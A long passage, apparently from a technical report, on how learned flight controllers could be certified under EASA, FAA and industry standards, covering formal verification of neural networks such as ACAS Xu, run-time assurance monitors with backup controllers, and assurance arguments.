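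According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives include numerical generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole design domain, including its corners. A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model may do on new inputs than it did in testing. For example, after 10,000 independent test flights, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is at most 1.2 percentage points above the observed one. This bound is far too loose to show that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. It also assumes that the test flights have the same distribution as flights in service.

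EASA leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the lack of regulatory guidance on tools and methods, and on how to turn assumptions about the operation into learning assurance requirements. This gap is large for a flight controller. An operator may know that an aircraft will fly in mountains, but somebody still has to convert that knowledge into a distribution of gusts for the simulator.

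### How much authority the AI has

EASA also sorts applications into levels by how the AI and its user divide the work. EASA (2026) summarised the levels in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and the June draft divides them further. The examples here are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Background analysis of engine data |
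| 1 | Helps a person perceive (1A) or decide (1B) | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Flying a manoeuvre while the pilot monitors it |
| 3 | Acts with full authority, with a person who steps in when alerted (3A) or with nobody (3B) | A delivery drone without continuous supervision |

These levels are separate from assurance levels A to D, which depend on how severe a failure would be. An AI that only advises the crew could still need a high assurance level if the crew had no time to check its advice.

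The pitch policy is hard to assign to a level. A pilot can disconnect it, which suggests Level 2. But it issues a command every 10 milliseconds, so a pilot who takes five seconds to respond lets 500 commands through. If the aircraft can stall within that time, the pilot's oversight is mostly nominal. EASA warns the Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks that the human have a workable role, with alerting, override and recovery.

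### From guidance to a proposed rule

EASA has developed its framework through concept papers, which give applicants non-binding objectives. It is now turning part of that material into rules.

| Date | Document | Learning methods | Levels of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Machine learning, without reinforcement learning | 1 and 2 | Published guidance |
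| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| June 2026 | Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

A controller that learns from rewards uses neither supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, nor unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

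A Notice of Proposed Amendment, or NPA, is EASA's formal draft of new regulatory material. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. EASA presents the NPA as its response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk AI must be incorporated into aviation rules. The NPA covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* confirms that EASA left reinforcement learning, generative AI and hybrid AI for a later extension.

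The proposal would also be incomplete for an aircraft designer whose model did fall within its scope. It sets high-level requirements that don't depend on the technology and does not amend the existing rules for each sector, as the training company CAE explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal or publish the second, which will apply the framework to individual aviation domains, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

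EASA says in its AI roadmap that it already applies the concept papers to real projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements written for one product when the existing rules don't cover a new feature. An applicant with a learned controller can therefore ask for a special condition now, but both sides would have to write it without an agreed method for reinforcement learning.

### What the June 2026 draft adds

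EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. EASA still listed the 239-page draft as "proposed" on 5 December 2026.

The most useful change for reinforcement learning is that learning assurance now covers training scenarios as well as data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that the applicant must show that the scenarios are correct, complete and representative, and that the model generalises to situations that were not in its training. For the pitch policy, the scenarios would include starting speeds, commanded angles, gusts and faults. Even a large set of scenarios would be incomplete without near-stall flight.

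The simulator and the reward affect what a policy learns as much as the scenarios do. The general framework gives an assessor reason to ask about both. EASA's conference paper states that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process that produced it, and the reward is surely part of that process.

The same paper suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants, on subjects that range from the system's intended function to monitoring in service. For a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, the questions about safety evidence and AI assurance would come to something like this:

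- **Reward.** Which safety requirement does each term represent, and can a policy gain reward by violating one?
- **Simulator.** Over what range do flight data support it, and which hazards can it not produce?
- **Scenarios.** Do they cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how do their frequencies compare with those in service?
- **Policy verification.** Does the frozen policy meet its requirements on new scenarios, and do small changes in the inputs leave its commands stable?

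Risk-averse training would help with the last question at most. A policy trained to optimize CVaR may do better in the abnormal scenarios, but the applicant still has to test it in them, and EASA's framework gives no certification credit for the choice of training objective.

The draft does propose credit for a *net safety benefit*. Traditionally, authorities consider what happens if a system fails and ignore the accidents it might prevent. A governance board at EASA could lower an AI's required assurance level by one if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The board could not lower the level for the most catastrophic failure conditions, or below a set floor.

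A learned system that helps crews recover from upsets would normally need level B if its worst failure is hazardous. Level C might be enough if the applicant could show that the system prevents more accidents than it causes. The evidence would have to compare operations with and without the system. Showing that the system has a lower CVaR than a risk-neutral policy wouldn't be enough, because that compares two learned controllers in a simulator.

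The draft also allows applicants to collect service experience in *shadow operations*. A learned controller could compute commands on ordinary flights while the conventional controller flew the aircraft. This would show which states occur in service and how the two controllers' commands differ, but not what the learned controller would have done next, because the aircraft never followed its commands. After a few seconds of disagreement, the learned controller would have brought the aircraft to a different state. A runway detector doesn't have this problem because its output doesn't change the next image.

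### Do EASA's first limits still hold?

EASA's draft guidance of early 2023 covered only supervised learning, and Ribeiro and colleagues took this limit as the starting point for their proposal on reinforcement learning. At first, EASA also accepted only offline learning, in which the developer freezes the model before approval, and excluded assurance levels A and B because there was too little experience with learned components.

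The drafts are no longer limited to supervised learning. The NPA includes unsupervised learning, and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper includes reinforcement learning. But the NPA is not yet a rule, and the concept paper is neither final nor binding, so a reinforcement learning project still has no finished European text to comply with.

The controllers trained in simulators at Delft meet the requirement for offline learning because their networks stop changing before flight. The requirement rules out a controller like the one that learned to fly the real Citation from scratch during each trial.

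The exclusion of levels A and B matters most for flight control. EASA's June announcement mentions the new learning methods and Level 3 but no change to this limit. The restrictions on the net safety benefit also suggest that EASA is still unwilling to relax its requirements on catastrophic failures. A designer should assume that a learned component at level A or B isn't acceptable in Europe unless EASA agrees otherwise for the project.

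### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began formal work on AI in about 2022, two years after EASA's first roadmap. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which is fixed once training ends, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. It can evaluate learned AI as a particular version of a product. Test results for learning AI apply only until the next update, so assurance would have to continue for as long as the aircraft flies.

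Reinforcement learning can produce either learned AI or learning AI. A pitch policy trained on CVaR in a simulator and then frozen is learned AI. The Citation's controller, which learns in flight, is learning AI, and its success in the last eleven trials is little evidence of how it would have changed in the next one. The choice of risk measure does not affect the classification.

The FAA uses *issue papers* for new technologies. An issue paper describes a question that existing rules and guidance don't settle, records the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and ends with the agreed way to show compliance. This lets both sides discuss a real function with a known severity, but the agreement applies to one project and usually stays confidential, so the next applicant may have to start again.

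The main example so far is a function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, that advises the crew on cruise altitude. Its assurance level is D. The FAA has approved Collins's method for showing compliance, but not machine learning in general. At level D, a network's lack of low-level requirements causes much less trouble, and the crew decides whether to follow the advice. Neither advantage applies to an airliner's pitch controller with full authority.

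Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported in June that the leaders of both authorities would regularly review certification pathways, flight deck automation and data-sharing. These reviews may bring the authorities' approaches closer together, but they track work in progress and give applicants no new criteria.

For an applicant in 2026, the European and American processes differ less than the usual description suggests, in which Europe starts from standards and the United States from applications. A European special condition and an American issue paper are both negotiated for a single product. Europe has more published text that applicants can use to prepare. The FAA's experience with the adviser gives them a precedent, though only for a function of the same kind.

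### The joint industry standard

Both authorities are expected to use a standard that industry in Europe and the United States is writing jointly. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, calls it ED-324, and SAE International calls it ARP6983. Their working groups published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021. In June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026.

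The standard describes a development process for the learned part of a system. The developer derives requirements for that part from the system, defines its design domain, manages the data, trains the model and verifies it. The developer then gives an exact description of the trained model to the software or hardware team, who implement it under the conventional standards. This division resembles the W and keeps the familiar process for everything engineers still write by hand.

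The first edition covers only levels C and D. This excludes any function on a large aeroplane that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure, but it excludes much less on a light single-engine aeroplane, where the FAA typically asks for no more than level C. A designer would still have to persuade the FAA that its 2011 guidance, written for conventional systems, suits a neural network with full authority over the elevator.

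Once the standard is published, each authority still has to recognise it as an accepted way to comply, and each has reasons to ask for more. Following a process standard mainly produces a description of development, while the FAA is more interested in an evaluation of the deployed model. EASA's framework is wider than any development process, and applicants also have to address explainability, the human role and ethics. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because a process built around data management includes no criteria for how good a simulator has to be.

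### Separate routes for drones

European rules divide drone operations into three categories. *Open* operations are low-risk flights within sight and need no authorisation, while *certified* operations need approvals like those for crewed aircraft. Between them is the *specific* category, where the operator usually carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). In outline, it works like this:

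1. The operator describes the flight, the drone and the area.
2. The size and speed of the drone and the population density give a ground risk class.
3. Mitigations such as a parachute lower that class.
4. The airspace gives an air risk class, which the operator can also reduce.
5. The two classes together determine the SAIL, from I to VI.
6. The SAIL determines which safety objectives the operator has to meet, and how strong the evidence must be.

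The controller doesn't come into the assessment until the last step. This suits a learned controller, because an operator can reduce the requirements on it by flying somewhere with less risk. A small drone can qualify for SAIL I or II if it flies in quiet airspace over a controlled area with nobody in it. EASA is more involved at higher SAILs. It verifies the design at SAIL IV, and SAIL V and VI require a type certificate, the formal approval of an aircraft design.

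As noted earlier, EASA's drone guidance on equipment and systems for SAIL IV to VI excludes AI. An operator using a learned controller at those levels can still calculate the SAIL, but has no ready-made way to show that the network meets its requirements.

In the United States, a drone under 25 kilograms that stays within the pilot's sight needs no airworthiness approval. Flights beyond visual line of sight have needed a waiver or an exemption, and companies that deliver goods for payment have also needed certification as air carriers. Some manufacturers have sought a type certificate, for which the FAA accepts *durability and reliability* testing of small drones. The drone must complete a set number of flight hours without losing control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside a planned site. The number of hours depends on the risk to people below.

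This kind of test evaluates the whole drone, so it matters less whether an engineer or a training algorithm chose the control law. But it supports only modest claims, because after 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 3 × 10⁻³ per hour.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight that would replace most individual waivers. Manufacturers would not need a type certificate, but would declare that their drones comply with FAA-accepted industry standards. A learned controller could compete on equal terms with conventional ones if those standards prescribe tests of the aircraft. But if they prescribe how to develop the software, the manufacturer, like an airliner maker, would be unable to trace requirements to the controller's weights.

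### Three applications

The table shows how three learned functions fit into these approval routes. The last row uses the earlier rule that n hours without a failure support an upper limit of 3/n on the hourly failure rate.

| | Cruise-level adviser | Small delivery drone | Airliner's inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect | Minor | Loss of the drone, possibly a death | Loss of the aircraft |
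| Required rigour | Level D | SAIL IV in the example below | Level A |
| EASA's level of AI | 1 | Probably 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Route in Europe | Special condition using Issue 02, if not trained by reinforcement learning | SORA, with design verification by EASA | None yet for a learned component |
| Route in the United States | Issue paper, with a precedent | Waiver, exemption or type certificate, or Part 108 as proposed | Issue paper, without a precedent |
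| Target per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion |

**The adviser** could be approved under something close to existing practice. A company could also train such a function by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for saving fuel and avoiding turbulence, and use CVaR to avoid advice that occasionally leads to a very bad flight. In Europe, using reinforcement learning would put the function outside the scope of Issue 02 and the NPA. A supervised model trained on past flights might do nearly as well and would be much easier to approve. In either case, the applicant has to defend the "minor" classification. Crews come to trust advice that is usually right, so the argument should rest on independent checks as well as the crew's judgement. Such checks include the aircraft's own performance limits and the controller's clearance for every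 change of altitude.

Drones are the most promising case for risk-sensitive training. Suppose a drone is 1.5 metres across, flies at less than 35 metres per second and delivers parcels in a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Under the current version of SORA, its ground risk class is 6, which means at least SAIL V. An effective parachute can lower the class to 5 and, outside the busiest airspace, the SAIL to IV, which permits about 10⁻⁴ losses of control per hour. A parachute that works independently of the neural network may therefore help an application for approval more than any change to α.

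Real flights can test the remaining target. A hundred drones flying four hours a day over controlled ground would complete 30,000 hours in 75 days. The manufacturer would have to freeze the policy throughout and show that the test area has the same gusts, obstacles and radio interference as the suburb. Training under a chance constraint would help because it makes a run without failures more likely. The nano-drone policies described earlier are far from meeting this standard.

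**The inner loop** meets almost none of the conditions for approval. It needs level A, which EASA has excluded and the joint standard doesn't cover. The net safety benefit can't lower the level, because the failure condition is catastrophic. Applicants can make any proposal under the FAA's process, but the precedent at level D doesn't resolve the questions that level A raises. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists applications that include runway detection, traffic detection, maintenance and conflict management, but no flight control law.

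A manufacturer that wants reinforcement learning in an airliner's control system would do better to choose the limited-authority design described earlier, in which the network corrects a conventional controller by at most two degrees. At level C, such a network would fall within the joint standard's limit on criticality. The target failure rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would still take 300,000 hours of flying without a failure to demonstrate.

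## Supplying further evidence with proofs, monitors and backup controllers

Testing alone is a slow way to support a safety claim, even for a learned controller with limited authority. Developers need less testing if they prove that the network never gives certain commands, or if they add a monitor that hands control to a simpler controller before the aircraft gets into danger. Proofs work well for single commands from small networks, but proofs about an aircraft's motion still cover only a few seconds of flight. The safety case for a learned flight controller therefore has to rely mainly on the monitor and the backup controller.

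### What a solver proves

A *formal verifier*, or solver, takes a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It proves that the condition holds for every input in those ranges, returns a *counterexample* that violates it, or runs out of time. For the pitch policy, a developer could allow any angle of attack from 12° to 20° and any pitch error and pitch rate in the design domain, then ask whether the network can ever command the nose up. Unlike a check on a grid of a million points, a proof also covers the inputs between the points.

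The solver works with bounds because it can't try every input. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(x, 0), another computes max(−x, 0), and the output is their sum. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, so the solver *branches* by splitting the range at x = 0. In each half, one neuron is always zero, so the bound falls to 1, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the number of cases can double with every neuron that could be either zero or positive.

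Eight teams took part in an annual competition for neural network verification in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven entered the next one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool combines branching with sloped bounds, which are tighter than fixed intervals, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

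A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel of an image to change. On much smaller image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the same tool left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. The pitch policy has only 128 neurons and three inputs, so a solver could probably answer the nose-up question quickly, even over wide ranges.

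Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds its numbers. An output very close to a limit can therefore satisfy it in the proof but violate it in flight. Developers can avoid most of this problem by proving a slightly stricter condition than they need. Solvers can also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. An applicant would want a second solver to confirm an important proof.

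### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, advises a drone to turn left or right to avoid another aircraft, the *intruder*. Its decision tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains. Researchers therefore approximated the tables of an early prototype with 45 neural networks that together need about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories combined with one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

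Each network has 300 neurons and takes as inputs the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: no action, a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. The networks were trained to imitate optimised tables, not by trial and error, but a solver can analyse them in the same way as a policy from reinforcement learning.

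The competition uses ten properties of these networks. It checks four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. One property requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The first solvers took from seconds to days per task, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

Some early proofs covered small regions of the input space. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 regions proved safe. The proofs ruled out every wrong advisory from the network in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

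Solvers also find faults. In slides on a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing, Cofer (2023) reports that one property held: the drone always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. Another property failed because the drone, contrary to its designers' intent, did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the model's minimum distance.

### Collisions that the properties missed

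A network can satisfy every such property and still let two aircraft collide, because each property covers a single advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the *closed loop*, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next inputs. They assumed easy conditions for the system, with an intruder flying straight at constant speed, perfect sensors and a drone that followed every advisory at once.

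They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks receive only finitely many inputs.
2. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets of states, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
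4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that set unreachable, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to count as the start of an encounter.

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions recurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°.

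Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the drone flies at 305 to 366 metres per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. Those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the proof would help few drones. At 294 metres per second, they found another collision. The proof also applies only to networks with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft.

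Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were also closing vertically. Across 150 million encounters at the same altitude, no collision involved a drone faster than 138 metres per second, but the backward search found one at 269. These counterexamples show the developer what to fix, but they don't provide a collision rate, and some may be extremely rare in service.

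*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports complete safety proofs for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. Bak and Tran describe an analysis of one of them that used 227 hours of processor time, even though it held both aircraft's speeds fixed.

### How far ahead a proof can reach

Most tools for verifying a flight controller work forwards in time. They start with a box that contains every possible starting state, bound the commands the network could give anywhere in it, and calculate a new box that contains every possible next state. They repeat this for each later step. If none of the boxes touches an unsafe state, every flight that starts in the first box is safe. But the boxes are always somewhat too large, and the excess accumulates. If each step made the box 10% wider than necessary, it would be about 117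 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps, and could no longer be used to distinguish a safe controller from a dangerous one.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard tasks. Their own tool, which splits the boxes as well as the neurons, solved the most. These four tasks show its range:

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Result with the new tool |
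|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle reaching a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 220 | 2 s | Requirement is false; reachable states computed in 15 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | No result |

None of the other five tools solved the comparison's discrete-time version of the quadrotor task either. The networks are about as large as the Citation's, so the difficulty comes from the aircraft's motion and the number of steps. No task had more than 50 steps, whereas a 30-second flight of the Citation has 3,000.

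The models are also much simpler than an aircraft. The attitude task has no gusts, and the aeroplane's network outputs forces and moments directly, so the model has no wing that could stall. A proof about such a model can help find design errors, but it can't support a claim about stall.

A developer can avoid the limit on time by proving that every step that starts in a safe region also ends there, as with the terminal sets used to protect training. The 2026 competition includes such problems for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and a related stability problem for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The quadrotor problem uses a small network to approximate the real dynamics, so a proof would apply to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

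### Monitors and backup controllers

*Run-time assurance* accepts that nobody can prove the learned controller safe, and limits what it can do to the aircraft. The main industry standard is F3269, published by the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, to give its title, was written for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. At each control step, a system built to it works like this:

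1. The learned controller, which the standard calls the *complex function*, proposes a command.
2. An *input manager* checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values and compares the sensors with one another and with known behaviour.
3. A *safety monitor* checks whether the aircraft, or the proposed command, has crossed a *trigger threshold*.
4. If not, a switch passes the learned controller's command to the aircraft. Otherwise the switch connects a *recovery function*, the backup controller.
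5. The backup steers the aircraft back inside the threshold, after which the monitor may return control to the learned controller.

The trigger threshold has to lie inside the actual safety limit, because recovery takes time and space. Suppose a drone must not descend below a minimum height. The margin it needs above that height is

margin = v · t + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the descent rate, t is the time from crossing the threshold until the backup starts to pull up, a is the upward acceleration it can achieve, and e is the largest altitude error. At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 5 m/s² and e = 5 metres, the drone falls 10 metres before the pull-up and 40 metres during it. The margin is therefore 55 metres.

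| Descent rate | Automatic backup, 0.5 s | Human backup, 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 65 m |
| 20 m/s | 55 m | 145 m |
| 40 m/s | 185 m | 365 m |

The monitor should calculate the margin from the current descent rate, because a fixed margin would be larger than necessary in a slow descent and dangerously small in a fast one. It must also assume that the learned controller makes things worse until the switch operates. If the controller accelerates the drone downward at 5 m/s² during that half second, the descent rate reaches 22.5 m/s and the necessary margin grows to 66 metres. With a margin of only 55 metres, the drone would break the limit by 11 metres.

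A larger margin reduces performance because the backup interrupts flights that were never in danger. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. In this example, the monitor could return control only once the drone has 20 metres more than the required margin.

The US Air Force already uses this design on its F-16s, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts escape paths, compares them with a terrain map, and flies the recovery itself if the pilot doesn't respond. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, cites the system as a notable success. Ground collision is a favourable case for this design because the danger is easy to define and an intact F-16 can reliably pull up.

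A learned inner loop is harder to protect. Under the standard, protection covers only states where the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can recover. A conventional backup depends on a reliable model of the aircraft, so it may fail after damage or in a spin, where a learned controller would be most useful. Run-time assurance is therefore better suited to learned controllers that improve ordinary flight than to those meant for emergencies.

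### Which parts need high assurance

ASTM requires the four protective parts to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets, but allows the complex function to remain unassured. The table shows how this applies to a learned pitch controller on an airliner, where a stall is catastrophic.

| Part | Task | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Supply trustworthy angle of attack and airspeed | Level A |
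| Safety monitor | Detect an approaching stall in time | Level A |
| Switch | Connect exactly one controller, without a jolt | Level A |
| Backup controller | Lower the nose and restore a safe angle of attack | Level A |
| Learned controller | Track the commanded pitch | May be lower |

Engineers can write and trace requirements for the first four parts in the usual way. The 12° rule from the certification example could become the monitor's threshold, tightened to leave room for recovery. Developers could also retrain the network without redesigning the protective parts, provided that the margin still covers anything the new policy could do during the switching delay.

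Brat and Pai are more cautious about the last row, and recommend that run-time assurance not remove any assurance duties for the function it protects. ASTM likewise warns designers not to use it to compensate for a poor design. The NASA position seems safer for flight control, because a monitor can have faults of its own and a bad network would trigger it far more often than a good one. Brat and Pai also want the monitor to be simpler than the system it observes, and independent enough that the same fault can't disable both. If both rely on one angle-of-attack sensor, a blocked sensor could mislead the controller and keep the monitor from detecting the error.

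### The X-62A flights

The best-known flights of learned controllers with humans as a safeguard took place on the X-62A (VISTA), a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested their agents in software simulation and then with hardware in the loop before flying them. One team trained a new type of network and had it flying the aircraft within six months.

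DARPA announced in April 2024 that the programme had completed 21 test flights. In September 2023 an AI agent on the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, first from defensive positions and later in closer, head-on engagements. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

These flights show that a learned agent can manoeuvre a fighter aggressively within a protected test, but they are weak evidence of its reliability. Even 21 flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure probability of 13% per flight, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. The 2025 paper adds that VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Neither account mentions a risk measure such as CVaR.

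### Can risk-averse training reduce takeovers?

If the monitor takes over once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor and backup together fail in one of every 100,000 takeovers, the crash rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. A more cautious policy that needed the backup a tenth as often would lower the rate to 10⁻⁸. Unlike crashes, takeovers are frequent enough to measure. About 300 hours without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once in 100 hours.

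This is probably the most practical role for risk-averse training in a safety case, but the calculation assumes that the remaining takeovers are no harder than the ones the policy avoids, and a cautious policy may prevent mainly the easy takeovers. An assessor might also refuse to accept any rate for a network's design errors and require a backup that is good enough no matter how often it has to act.

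The risk-averse flight studies discussed earlier did not use a backup controller, so they offer only indirect evidence of how risk aversion affects takeovers. In Homola and colleagues' study, the conservative Citation agents learned to stay within the flight limits sooner than the risky ones, but faults disturbed them more easily, so they might trigger a backup more often in an emergency. In Zhang and colleagues' study, extra caution also made the boat collide more often. A lower α may therefore not reduce takeovers, and a developer would have to count them for each policy with the same monitor. Training with the monitor active and penalising each takeover would target takeovers more directly than lowering α.

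A distributional critic could also alert the monitor when the worst outcomes it predicts become more severe. The nano-drone at Delft used such predictions in a similar way, but the published results cover how well it flew and don't show whether the predicted risks were correct.

If the critic's predictions are used to trigger a warning, they have to be *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes predicted to occur 5% of the time do occur about 5% of the time. A developer can test this by collecting 1,000 states in which the aircraft is close to a stall, continuing the flight from each, and counting how often the return falls below the critic's predicted 0.05-quantile. The count should be about 50. If it is 150, returns that low are three times as common as predicted in the states where the warning matters most, and good calibration in ordinary flight would not make up for that.

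Even a good warning system can give too many false alarms. If it checks every ten seconds and gives a false alarm in one check in 1,000, it will average 0.36 false alarms an hour. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours, there will be 360 false alarms for every real danger.

The critic would also be a poor replacement for a simple monitor. It is another network without traceable requirements, and it learned from the same simulator as the policy, so it may miss the same hazards. A more sensible design would let the critic trigger the backup early but never override the conventional threshold.

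### Joining the evidence in an argument

An *assurance argument* sets out a safety claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a six-stage method for building one, adapted from a method for supervised learning. The last column shows how each stage applies to the pitch controller.

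| Stage | Main output | For the pitch controller |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Stay below 12° angle of attack in the design domain |
| Safety requirements | Requirements the training team can use | Limits on takeovers and on nose-up commands |
| Data management | Training, internal test and verification plans | Gusts, faults, starting states and a validated simulator |
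| Model learning | Trained model and development log | Frozen policy, reward and tail level α |
| Model verification | Results from an independent team | Solver proofs, random flights and near-stall flights |
| Model deployment | Integration results and a log of errors | Tests with the monitor, backup and real computer |

The training team is not allowed to see the verification plan, so it cannot tune the policy to the final tests. If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. They would record α in the development log with the other design choices.

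Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, collide on at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent test, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
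| Start close to the obstacle, 250 missions | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed when it started close to the obstacle, so the verification team recommended returning to the planning stage. If the problem recurred in deployment, a possible remedy would be a *shield*, a form of run-time assurance that replaces dangerous commands with a safe one.

The example's weaknesses are also instructive. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the tests compare it with the average, which is 15.5. Many missions could still take far more than 20 steps, and a chance constraint or a CVaR limit would have revealed any that did. The success rate of 60.2% has a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The published formal properties also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written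 they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. This is surely a misprint, but a solver would have tried to prove it, so somebody has to check the properties as carefully as the proofs.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report on research done for the FAA from September 2021 to September 2024, is similarly cautious about the available methods, including run-time assurance. It concludes that AI could transform aviation, but that safety-critical use will require significant advances in both assurance and certification. It recommends AI-specific standards and certification processes, better ways to manage uncertainty in models, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. Flight control still needs those advances in assurance, because even the newer solvers can't prove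 five seconds of quadrotor flight.

In a second FAA report, published a month later, Paul, Prince and colleagues try to make a safety argument at the strictest assurance level. Their test case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) is a learned system that helps an aircraft line up with the runway. Their approach, called Overarching Properties, requires evidence that the developers defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last of these would be the hardest to show for a learned pitch controller, because a solver can rule out only the harmful commands that an engineer has thought to specify.
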